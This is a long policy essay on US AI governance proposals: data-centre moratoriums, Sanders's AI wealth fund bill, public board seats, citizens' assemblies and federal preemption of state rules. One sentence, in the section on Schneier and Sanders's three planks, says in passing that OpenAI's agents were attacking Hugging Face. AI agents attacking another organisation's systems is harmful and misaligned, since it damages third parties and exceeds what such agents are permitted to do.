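A better argument for a moratorium is that construction is easy to observe. Nobody can hide a 100 MW data centre with its own substation, and the IEA already tracks AI data centres by satellite. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to enforce, because officials would have to define superintelligence and developers can conceal what their models can do. If the goal is to slow AI, restricting data centres is one of the few measures a government could enforce without the industry's cooperation.

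Whether a town should use its planning powers to act on concerns about AI itself is a separate question. Suppose Millbrook's councillors reject Alder's proposed data centre because they fear that AI will take people's jobs or escape human control. American courts generally expect a zoning decision to protect local health, safety or welfare. Alder would argue that the same model will run in another town and affect Millbrook's workers just as much. The councillors therefore have a reason to cite water use instead. If they do, Alder could spend millions on closed-loop cooling and still be refused, and residents who did care about water would not find out what terms they could have had.

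The councillors can answer that nobody else has asked Millbrook's opinion of AI. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and a town has no duty to host an industry it considers dangerous. This argument has some merit, because refusing to take part differs from forbidding others to, and 100 refusals may persuade Congress to act. But Understanding AI suggests that many local opponents may lose interest after they have defeated the site near them. The data centres then go to places with weaker zoning or a greater need for tax revenue, where residents are no more likely to want them.

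A town's refusal of a data centre is easiest to defend when the harm is local and the council states its real reasons. Slowing AI affects hundreds of millions of people who can't vote in Millbrook, so a national legislature should make that decision. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill would have Congress do so, and its sponsors say openly that they want to "give democracy a chance to catch up". But a limit on the largest training runs would slow frontier development more directly than restricting data centres, and would let hospitals and job-seekers keep the AI services they have.

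Sanders could reply that the breadth of the moratorium is useful because it would give the industry a reason to support the laws that would end it. This might work on a company that urgently needs to expand, but a developer that already owned enough data centres, and whose competitors didn't, would have less reason to want the moratorium to end soon.

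## Public ownership, public directors and citizens' assemblies

A town can refuse a data centre, but it has no say over what the models inside it do or who profits from them. Some American politicians want the public to have a say in both, through shares in AI companies and seats on their boards. Others would let randomly chosen citizens decide some of the rules that models follow.

### A share of the profits and a share of the decisions

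An ordinary share gives its owner part of a company's profits and a vote on its directors, but a government can have one of these rights without the other. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on its board. Taxpayers gain if Intel's shares rise, but they don't decide what Intel makes. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel pays no dividend but lets the government veto some of the company's decisions. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* lists both deals.

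The AI industry's own offers mostly concern profits. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was floating a 5% public stake in each leading company. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have control as well as a share of the profits. He told the Associated Press, in an interview that Newsday published, that people who make such offers may hope to buy off the public.

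| Arrangement | Public's share of the profits | Public's say in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake | About 10% | No seat on the board |
| U.S. Steel golden share | None | A veto over some decisions |
| Altman's reported idea | 5% | At most a small vote |
| Sanders's wealth fund bill | 50% | Half of the votes, which a commission casts |
| Abdul El-Sayed's plan | 50% | A majority of directors |
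| A citizens' council on model rules | None | A choice of rules for models the government buys |

### The wealth fund bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it virtually no chance of passing, and it will lapse in January 2027 with the session's other bills. It is still the most detailed American plan for public ownership of AI companies.

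The bill would make each large AI company pay a tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the government. Existing investors would keep their shares, but one who had owned 10% of the company would then own only 5%. The government would also get half of every class of shares, so a founder whose special shares carry 60% of the votes would drop to 30%.

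The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI, which includes data centres, chips and computers for AI, commercial robots, and models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Suppose Birch, which sells a model to hospitals, has sales of exactly $200 million and is worth $5 billion. One more dollar of sales would cost its owners $2.5 billion, so Birch would have a strong reason to turn customers away. A tax that began at a few percent and rose with the company's size would avoid this.

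Sanders calls the tax "one-time", but a company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued new ones. Suppose Alder, the very large developer, is worth $200 billion after paying the tax, split equally between the fund and private owners. It then raises $20 billion from new investors to buy chips. Alder is now worth $220 billion, and the fund must still hold half, so its stake grows to $110 billion. The new investors expect $20 billion of shares, which leaves the original private owners with $90 billion, $10 billion less than before the company raised money. Alder would probably borrow instead, and a company with large debts has less left to pay victims after a disaster.

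Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. This differs from Sitaraman and Pascal's idea of separating cloud computing from AI products, because Alder could keep both its models and its data centres. For a company like Google, 90 days seems far too short.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the fund's votes and choose its directors. The President would appoint the seven commissioners to five-year terms, with the Senate's consent, from lists from the leaders of the two houses. One commissioner would represent labour and another public safety, and others would need experience in AI, privacy or managing a large fund. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

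These are most of the goals people have for AI regulation, and the bill doesn't rank them. If Alder's engineers wanted three months to repair a safeguard, the delay would serve public safety but perhaps not solvency. The bill leaves the fund's seven directors largely free to decide which goal matters most. They could put any of the five ahead of Alder's profits, and no shareholder could sue them for it.

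Alder's owners would probably sue over the tax. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes and to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population. The bill calls the tax an excise tax, which would not have to be divided this way, but a court might treat it as a direct tax despite the name.

### What the dividend depends on

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* promises that a 5% annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right before the fund's running costs, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of roughly 342 million people. But the payment would rise and fall with the value of the companies in the fund.

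| Value of all the companies | Value of the fund | 5% payout | Per person | Total dividends needed to fund the payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $28 trillion | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,050 | $1,400 billion |
| $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $700 billion |
| $7 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 | $350 billion |
| $2.8 trillion | $1.4 trillion | $70 billion | $205 | $140 billion |

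The two best-known developers would supply only a small part of the $7 trillion. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn, and Newsday put Anthropic's at $965 billion in June. Half of their combined value would be less than $1.2 trillion, about a sixth of the fund. Most of the rest would have to come from chipmakers and the AI businesses of the technology giants. The estimate assumes that investors would pay as much for the shares after the law passed, even though half the votes would belong to a commission that may put other goals before profit.

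The last column shows a bigger problem. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, although he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. Private shareholders would get half of every dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. All the companies in the S&P 500 together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024.

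The fund could sell shares instead. The text provides only that no payout may *require* a sale, although Roll Call reports that the fund wouldn't be allowed to sell. If the commission sold 5% of its shares every year to fund the dividend, its half of Alder would shrink to about 30% in ten years, and its voting power would shrink too.

Sanders compares the plan with Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Those payments varied a lot even though Alaska's fund invests across many industries, while the AI fund would invest in only one. Norway's fund, another of his examples, owns at most 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24.

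Sanders told the AP that the public wouldn't lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble", and the government would indeed put no cash into the shares. But a family that had come to rely on $4,000 a year would lose most of that income if the payment fell to $800, and the tax would already have halved the AI shares in people's retirement savings.

If the goal is only to share the money from AI, an ordinary tax is simpler than public ownership. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prefers broad-based taxes to any public stake. But a tax on profits raises nothing while a company makes losses, even if its rising share price makes the owners very rich. The best financial argument for a public stake is that it gives the public part of that gain.

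### El-Sayed's public directors

Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official, published an AI plan in June 2026 while running for the Senate in Michigan. He won in November by about 52% to 46% (WKAR, *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan Senate race, making history*, 2026) and will take his seat in January. He supports Sanders's fund but told The New Republic that "we also need some control" (*A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*).

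*First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026) proposes that the public appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors at each frontier developer. On a board of eleven, the public would choose six directors and the shareholders five. The six public directors could stop the developer from releasing a model even if every private owner wanted to release it.

Sanders's bill already provides some control, and possibly more than El-Sayed's plan. If shareholders divided a ten-seat board in proportion to their votes, the fund would get five seats and could block decisions but not force them through. But American companies commonly let shareholders vote on each seat separately. A fund that always cast its full 50% could then win all ten, unless every other shareholder turned out and voted together against it. The bill requires the commission to take as many seats as it can. The main advantage of El-Sayed's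 method is that the majority doesn't depend on owning shares, so Congress could adopt it without the fund and its financial risks.

His plan doesn't specify who would appoint the directors or how an election would work. If the President appointed them, Alder would have six directors who owed their jobs to one politician. If the public elected them, most voters would know little about the candidates, and Alder's investors could spend heavily on the ones they liked. The plan would bar public directors from later working for a major technology company, which would remove one temptation but deter some people who understand AI.

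A director also depends on managers for information and normally has to keep it confidential. If an elected director learned that Alder had cut a safety test short, she could vote to delay the release but couldn't easily tell voters why, so they would have trouble judging whether to re-elect her.

Other parts of the plan may change less than they seem to. It would require frontier developers to become public benefit corporations, which have to balance profit against a public purpose, but OpenAI and Anthropic already are. It would also make Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta sell "controlling interests" in AI developers, but Microsoft held only about 27% of OpenAI after its 2025 reorganisation. On a literal reading, Microsoft might not have to sell anything.

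El-Sayed told Bridge Michigan that enforcement could come through utility rules instead of board seats, and suggested banking oversight as a model. Another option is a golden share, which could let a public body veto the release of a model that a licensed verifier had judged unsafe, but leave hiring, prices and product design to the company. This would give the public much less power than a majority of the board, but voters could more easily judge whether the public body had used its veto well.

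### How a citizens' assembly reaches a decision

A citizens' assembly replaces elected representatives with people chosen by lottery. Suppose Congress wants 100 people to decide how chatbots should answer questions about elections. The organisers write to 20,000 households, and 800 people agree to take part. A computer then draws a group of 100 that matches the population in age, sex, region and education. The draw corrects for those four traits, but not for the interest in politics that led the 800 to volunteer.

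The members then hear from witnesses with opposing views, discuss the question in small groups, draft proposals and vote. A facilitator makes sure that a few confident people don't dominate the discussion. Choosing the witnesses gives the organisers considerable power, because an assembly that hears only from Alder's engineers will probably reach different conclusions from one that also hears from teachers and election officials.

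The British think tank Demos is testing a way to involve more people. Its *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial about social care in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents first answered a question about their priorities. Forty-one of them, chosen by lottery to reflect the borough, discussed the answers in three online sessions. The wider group could then comment on or object to their ideas before the 41 reached a conclusion.

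The effect of a citizens' assembly depends on who receives its recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion. The government put the constitutional question to a referendum, and 66% voted for the change in 2018. The same assembly might have achieved nothing if ministers had only promised to consider its recommendation.

### Public exercises on AI

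In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran "Collective Constitutional AI", the best-known exercise in having the public help write a model's rules. A model's "constitution" is a document of principles that its developer uses in training. About 1,000 American adults proposed principles on a website and voted on one another's, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements that people with different general outlooks supported, removed duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as training instructions.

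About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from the exercise about disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The public therefore had some influence, but Anthropic chose which principle to use. The participants also voted without the briefings and discussions that a citizens' assembly provides.

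JBizNews' *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong*, by a former Facebook engineer, claims that assemblies are already shaping AI policy in Taiwan, Britain and Belgium, but gives no figures. Taiwan is the strongest example. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people and selected about 450 of those who responded to discuss online fraud, including advertisements with AI-generated fakes of famous people. Participants strongly supported making platforms verify their advertisers, and in July parliament passed a law requiring this. Fraud was already a political issue in Taiwan, so the law might have passed without the assembly.

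In November 2026 about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI among the topics. They had met in three sessions over three months. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission expects the proposals to "inform" its work. That wording commits the Commission to very little, though it's too early to know whether anything will change.

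In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes giving an assembly more power. After a three-month briefing, 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years and choose three constitutions. Companies that want certain federal contracts would have to train their models on one of them. AI developers, research groups and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions, which CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would check for risks.

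Because the council's choice is linked to contracts, it has consequences that the EU panel's choice lacks. However, if only AI companies have the expertise to write a workable constitution, the council will mostly choose among their drafts. The council also wouldn't decide whether Alder should build a more powerful model. And a constitution can't guarantee that training will make a model follow its rules, such as a rule against helping with a weapon.

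### Does AI need more democracy?

The usual argument for democratic control is about legitimacy, meaning the right to make decisions that others have to live with. A few unelected executives make choices that affect almost everyone's work and safety. El-Sayed's plan quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "deeply uncomfortable" with this. According to the argument, people subject to so much power should have a share in it. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, adds that nearly 8 in 10 Americans consider AI regulation urgent but few trust the federal government or technology executives to handle it. Public participation could produce rules that more people accept.

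The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disagrees in "Against 'Democratizing AI'", a paper first published in 2022. He opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, for five reasons:

1. Building AI doesn't in itself create a demand for democratic legitimacy.
2. Existing democratic institutions can already govern AI, so new forms of participation are redundant.
3. Participation takes time and money, which creates unfairness of its own.
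4. Participants can overlook important moral problems.
5. More participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

The first claim is plausible for most software, since a company that sells a dictation app can't imprison people who disobey it, as a state can. But the clerk who loses her job to Alder's model never agreed to use it, and neither did the hospital that criminals attack with it. Himmelreich's supporters can answer that cars and factory closures also affected people who hadn't agreed to them, and governments handled both through ordinary laws. So the disagreement is largely about how powerful AI companies will become. Someone who expects one of them to control systems that outperform whole governments has a much stronger case for treating its power as political.

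The claim about redundancy is more accurate about what governments could do than about what the US government has done. Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive AI law, and the Commerce Department's secret letter to Anthropic involved no public process. But a citizens' assembly needs Congress or an agency to act on its conclusions, so if Congress is the obstacle, an assembly can only pressure it.

Cost is a much stronger objection to public participation in every decision than to participation in a few. Paying the 100 members of Frazier's council $60,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which is tiny by the industry's standards. Pay also lets people take part who couldn't afford to serve without it. But nobody could run an assembly for each new model, and people who follow such decisions unpaid tend to have free time or a financial interest.

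Himmelreich is right that assembly participants can miss things. An American assembly, for instance, might ignore a model's users abroad. But parliaments and company boards have the same weakness.

His last point is most convincing when a minority suffers the harm. If hiring software rejects qualified disabled applicants, they need an enforceable right against discrimination, because a vote might go against them. The point is less convincing when people object to the concentration of power itself, because giving them a share of that power directly addresses their objection.

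Himmelreich would make the agencies that carry out decisions more democratic, rather than involve the public in more decisions or leave everything to companies. An assembly could fit into such an agency if it handled a question of values. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an Under Secretary could ask 100 citizens how much catastrophic risk they would accept for faster medical research, then publish a reason for following or rejecting their answer.

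### The state as owner and regulator

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares in companies is like a referee with a stake in the teams. Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that Sanders's plan would give the state an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail.

The size of this conflict depends on the decision. If the Commerce Secretary suspended Alder's newest model for 90 days and Alder's value fell by 10%, from $200 billion to $180 billion, the fund would lose $10 billion. That would reduce the annual payout by $500 million, or about $1.50 per person. Hardly anyone would notice, and some of Alder's customers would move to competitors that the fund also half owns. But if Congress considered a rule that would halve the whole industry's value, such as a strict moratorium on data centres, each American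 would stand to lose about $510 a year, so public ownership would make the broadest safety measures the hardest to pass.

Supporters can reply that the state already shares in the companies' success through the 21% federal tax on their profits, yet it still regulates banks and drug companies. The fund would also make the public's interest more visible, since every household would receive a payment labelled as coming from AI.

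The bill prohibits using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company. Congress could still use other money, and would face more pressure to do so if the companies' collapse also ended everyone's dividend. A better protection is to keep the owner and the regulator apart. Norway's trade ministry manages the state's majority stake in the oil company Equinor, while other agencies regulate drilling and safety. Sanders's bill puts the commission in the Treasury and the FRONTIER Act makes the Commerce Department responsible for safety orders, but both secretaries answer to the president.

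### A president who steers the commission

In August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then days later announced the government's stake in the company. A president who could influence the directors of every AI company could try to influence what their models say, as he could with a government chatbot, or press them to drop a safety measure before an election.

The bill offers some protection. The President could remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. From January 2027, with Democrats in control of both houses, Trump would have to choose from lists that Democratic leaders had written.

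The lists would protect much less when one party held both Congress and the presidency. The minority would be consulted on five of the seven seats but couldn't add a name. All seven terms would also end at about the same time, so one president could replace the whole commission. Courts may not uphold the rule on removal either. In 2025, the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of other commissions, who had similar protection, while their lawsuits continued. Longer, staggered terms would help, as would letting the minority party write some of the lists.

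### Competition between companies with the same owner

American Action Forum warns that a common owner would weaken competition. Suppose Alder could cut its prices and take customers from a rival, earning $100 million more while the rival lost $130 million. Alder's private owners would want the price cut. The fund owns half of both companies, so it would gain $50 million from Alder and lose $65 million on the rival. A commission that cared only about the fund's returns would vote against the cut, and customers would keep paying the higher price.

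Economists disagree about how much shared ownership affects competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that shared ownership by large investment funds had made American airline tickets 3% to 7% more expensive, but other researchers dispute their method. Sanders's commission would have more votes than those funds and a legal duty to promote fair competition.

The bill forbids the commission from voting in any way that coordinates competing companies' conduct or has that effect. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same goals. Strict enforcement could also obstruct safety testing. If the commission wanted every developer to spend an extra month on safety tests, it would have to vote for the delay at all of them, because a company that waited alone would lose customers. The bill appears to prohibit coordinating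 release dates in this way. Congress could add an exception for safety measures that a regulator had approved in public, or have the regulator impose the delay on every developer, including those with no public ownership.

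## Combining the goals in one set of laws

The commission in Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund bill would have to pursue five goals with one main tool, the votes attached to its shares. Under a rule that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen set out in 1952, a government generally needs at least as many independent tools as it has goals, so arrangements like this tend to disappoint.

### Why one licence can't do everything

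Suppose officials want three things from an AI law: a low risk of catastrophe, 80 million people using strong models, and pay of $22 an hour for office clerks. Their only instrument is a licence, which they can make stricter on a scale from 0 to 10. Without a licence, the risk is 10 on some index, 100 million people use the models and clerks earn $20 an hour. Each step up the scale cuts the risk by 1 and the number of users by 8 million, because some developers delay their models or give up. It does nothing for clerks. (All these figures are invented.)

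Officials have to set the licence at 7 to cut the risk to 3, which leaves 44 million users. They can't set it above 2.5 if they want to keep 80 million users, and at 2.5 the risk is 7.5. Clerks' pay doesn't rise at any licence setting.

A subsidised public service could bring in the missing 36 million users, and a union contract could add $2 an hour. Officials can use these two instruments and the licence to meet all three targets, but they have to set the instruments together. Suppose every 40 million people on the public service add 1 point of risk, because a few of them are criminals. The licence then has to rise to about 8.1, and the service has to reach 45 million people. An agency that set the licence without knowing about the service would miss its target.

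The instruments also have to be independent, meaning that they affect the targets in different proportions. A compulsory audit is not independent of the licence if both reduce access by 8 million users for each point of risk they remove.

The rule applies to exact targets, and politicians often settle for less. If they would accept a risk level of 5 and a total of 60 million users, a licence set at 5 would achieve both. So Bengio and Privitera may be right that governments can have progress, safety and participation together, as long as nobody insists on too much of any one.

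Legislators might try to solve the problem by attaching conditions to the licence, such as fair pay and free accounts. The penalty for breaking any of these conditions would then be the same, losing the licence. If Alder, the very large developer, passed every safety test and then underpaid its clerks, the regulator would have to either switch off a safe model that millions of people use or ignore the breach. It would probably ignore the breach. A fine for underpayment would be easier to use.

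### Six packages compared

The table compares six packages against the four main goals. SB 53 and the EU AI Act are laws, and the other four are proposals.

| Package | Safety from catastrophe | Broad access | Worker and community control | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Advances: safety frameworks, incident reports | Advances on paper: CalCompute has no funding yet | Advances slightly: protects some staff who report dangers | Ignores |
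| FRONTIER Act | Advances: audits, verifiers, emergency orders | Ignores; an emergency order would hinder it | Ignores, but leaves most state rules alone | Ignores |
| EU AI Act | Advances: compulsory tests for the largest models | Advances slightly: lighter duties for open models | Advances slightly: employers will have to tell workers about high-risk systems | Advances slightly: developers record energy use |
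| El-Sayed's plan | Advances: evaluation before release | Advances indirectly: money for training and small firms | Advances: a public majority on boards | Not one of its main parts |
| Schneier and Sanders | Not one of its three planks | Advances: public models | Advances: local agreements, seats on boards | Advances: clean power, storage, an energy tax |
| Ramzanali and Lenhart | Advances: compulsory testing | Advances: more competition | Advances slightly: protection from surveillance | Not one of the agency's main tasks |

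Besides public directors, Abdul El-Sayed wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate models before release, The New Republic reports. He would spend the wealth fund's money on education, job training, unemployment benefits and loans to small businesses.

The laws that do most about catastrophe do little for workers or the environment. Schneier and Sanders have the opposite gap.

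### Schneier and Sanders's three planks

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote their November essay for Democrats preparing for the new Congress and the 2028 presidential campaign. They credit politicians with proposals on public shares, a say for workers, and AI companions, but they think three problems still lack an answer: inequality from the growing wealth of big technology companies, unequal access to AI, and uses of AI that exploit consumers and workers.

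Their first plank would curb the power of the largest companies, starting with the data-centre agreements, clean power and storage they want Congress to require. The second would build AI that works for everyone, and the third would put people in charge of where the technology is used. An Israeli reprint, News1's *הדמוקרטים חייבים תוכנית רגולציה נחרצת שתבלום את ענקיות הבינה המלאכותית* (2026), lists public models, representation on company boards and an energy tax on data centres among the measures.

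Board members' influence depends on which company's board they sit on. A worker on the board of Rowan, the warehouse company, could question the software that recommends dismissals. A public representative on Alder's board would have more influence over what the model can do, but none over how Rowan uses it.

The plan follows Tinbergen's rule fairly well because each goal gets its own tool, but the tools still affect one another. If the energy tax were $5 per megawatt-hour, a university running a public model in a 20-megawatt data centre would owe $876,000 a year, which it might otherwise spend on giving people access. Congress could exempt the university, but the university would then have less reason to save electricity. A fixed annual grant of $876,000 would be better because the university would still pay the tax and could keep whatever it saved by using less electricity.

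In June, Nathan Sanders and Schneier had applied similar reasoning to the senator's wealth fund. They wrote in the Guardian article *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that they didn't oppose the fund outright but saw better ways to achieve the senator's goals.

The main weakness of the three planks is that none deals with catastrophic risk. A public model and a clean electricity supply would not have helped anyone notice that OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. Democrats could solve this by passing the FRONTIER Act as well, but the two laws would compete for votes and time in Congress.

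Schneier and Sanders also want Democrats to reject campaign money from AI billionaires and bar members of Congress from trading stocks. These measures would make it harder for companies to weaken whichever instruments Congress chose, but they wouldn't advance any of the four goals directly.

### One agency for several goals

Ramzanali and Lenhart take their idea of regulatory debt from software. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham used the term "technical debt" for the shortcuts that engineers take to finish a product on time. Each new feature then takes more work to add, until the engineers have to stop and rebuild the foundations.

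They argue that Congress has taken the same kind of shortcuts for 50 years. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricted what federal agencies could do with personal records, but not what companies could do with them. In 1988 Congress protected video rental records, after a reporter obtained those of Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork. Other laws covered particular kinds of health, bank and school data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to fill the gaps with its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices. AI companies now train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, which Congress never properly regulated.

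They propose a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, encourage competition, protect data from surveillance and theft, and prepare for the next technology. Its powers would have to reach beyond AI developers, because people use AI through search engines, browsers and app stores, and the models run on a few companies' cloud computers.

If Alder doubled the price of the computing power it rents to Birch, few hospitals might be able to afford Birch's hospital model. A regulator responsible only for safety might approve the model and never learn why so few hospitals used it. A regulator that also had power over competition could investigate Alder's price. It could also see that a proposed safety rule would drive Birch out of business and look for a cheaper rule.

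An agency can hold several policy instruments and set them together, though it isn't itself an instrument in Tinbergen's terms. This is an advantage over having one department test models and another subsidise them, but one bad appointment could weaken all the instruments at once. Building a new agency also takes years, while the FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary 180 days to write the first rules.

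Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that a narrow measure may be better than nothing, but they worry that it adds to the debt. The history of privacy law partly supports them, since Congress still hasn't passed a general privacy law for companies. But industry opposition could explain that just as well as narrower laws could.

Narrow powers can also become part of a larger agency later. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and moved powers to it from seven existing agencies. Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act now and move the Under Secretary's office into a larger agency later, although it might not do so without another crisis.

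### Preemption as the price of a federal law

AI companies could accept stricter federal rules in return for relief from state ones. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said some members of Congress have "deep reservations" about an AI law that doesn't limit other regulation. Supporters of a safety law can therefore offer preemption of state rules in exchange for those members' votes.

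The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed in May 2025 (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). It offered states almost nothing. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose an AI race with China. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. By then Colorado had replaced that law with a weaker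 one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have influenced the state, which would mean that legal pressure can weaken state rules even if the government never wins a case.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that combined safety duties with a three-year limit on state AI laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that technology companies would use the limit to get state protections struck down in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

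A federal ceiling stops states from demanding more than federal law does, while a federal floor lets them add stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act of July was still a ceiling, but a much narrower one. It would bar states and towns from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in outside auditing, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk.

The table compares that version with Anthropic's leaked draft. The entries for the July bill are based on the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, and those for Anthropic's draft are based on Cimino's explanation and Ramzanali and Lenhart's account. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from these descriptions.

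| State or local rule | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports (California, New York) | Ends | Ends |
| Outside audits of developers (Illinois) | Ends | Ends, but Anthropic has promised states a role in standards for evaluators |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Probably stays | Stays |
| Protection of children | Stays | Stays |
| Negligence lawsuits | Stay | Stay |
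| Limits on dismissal by software (SB 947) | Stays | Probably stays |
| Data-centre permits and local agreements | Stay | Probably stay |

California might argue that the word "new" in the July bill excludes SB 53 because it was already in force. But Trahan's office names SB 53 as a target, so a court would have to choose between the bill's wording and what its sponsors say they meant.

### What workers and towns would keep

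Rowan's packers would lose nothing under the July bill. SB 947 restricts employers who use software, and the July bill leaves states free to regulate users. The town of Millbrook could still limit the noise from Alder's data centre, because a noise limit has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

A few rules would involve both safety and local control. If California required Alder to show its safety tests to a committee elected by its employees, the bill would probably block the requirement, because it would be a duty of transparency about catastrophic risk. Likewise, Millbrook couldn't make Alder publish a risk assessment of the models in its data centre as a condition of the permit. The employees' union could still negotiate for the committee's right to see the tests, since a contract isn't a state law.

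The June draft would have been a worse bargain for workers. Its broad three-year limit might have blocked new state rules on workplace software, and in return workers would mainly have got safety tests that do nothing for their jobs. The narrower clause is fairer because the safety advocates who want a federal safety law are also the ones who give up state safety laws to get it.

On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum for the states instead of a maximum. More protective state laws would survive, but someone would have to decide which laws those are. Suppose a state requires Alder to report any attack that causes $10 million in damage and gives it 15 days. The FRONTIER Act allows only 72 hours but covers fewer attacks, so neither law is more protective in every respect. A court could compare the laws clause by clause and require Alder to report every attack the state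 law covers, while meeting the federal deadline for those that both laws cover. Congress should write this approach into the law, or companies will spend years arguing about it.

The industry's case for a ceiling is mostly about cost. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, a figure that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate is also of little use for judging the FRONTIER Act, which would displace only three kinds of rule for a handful of developers.

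CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most. He is probably right about rules for ordinary websites and apps, but few small businesses use 10^26 operations to train a model.

Keith reports a possible compromise from Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC, in which Congress could find the strongest state protections and match them in a national law. Companies would get a common standard, and the public would lose little at first. But if the law permanently barred states from going further, they couldn't step in when a new danger appeared and Congress was slow to act. Illinois, for example, decided to require outside audits before Congress did, and other states would be unable to take similar steps.

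### Congress after the elections

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump remains president. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats need at least four Republican votes there. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House.

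In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute expects the threat of a veto to rule out heavy regulation and leave room for a light-touch law. That threat also makes preemption more valuable to Democrats as something to trade. But Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, so the states they govern now have more to lose from a federal ceiling on state rules.

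Electricity bills may be an easier subject. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would, among other things, direct the federal energy regulator to protect customers from data centres' costs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the Senate still has to consider amendments and hold a final vote. Seventy-three votes would be enough to override a veto in the Senate, though some of those senators leave in January.

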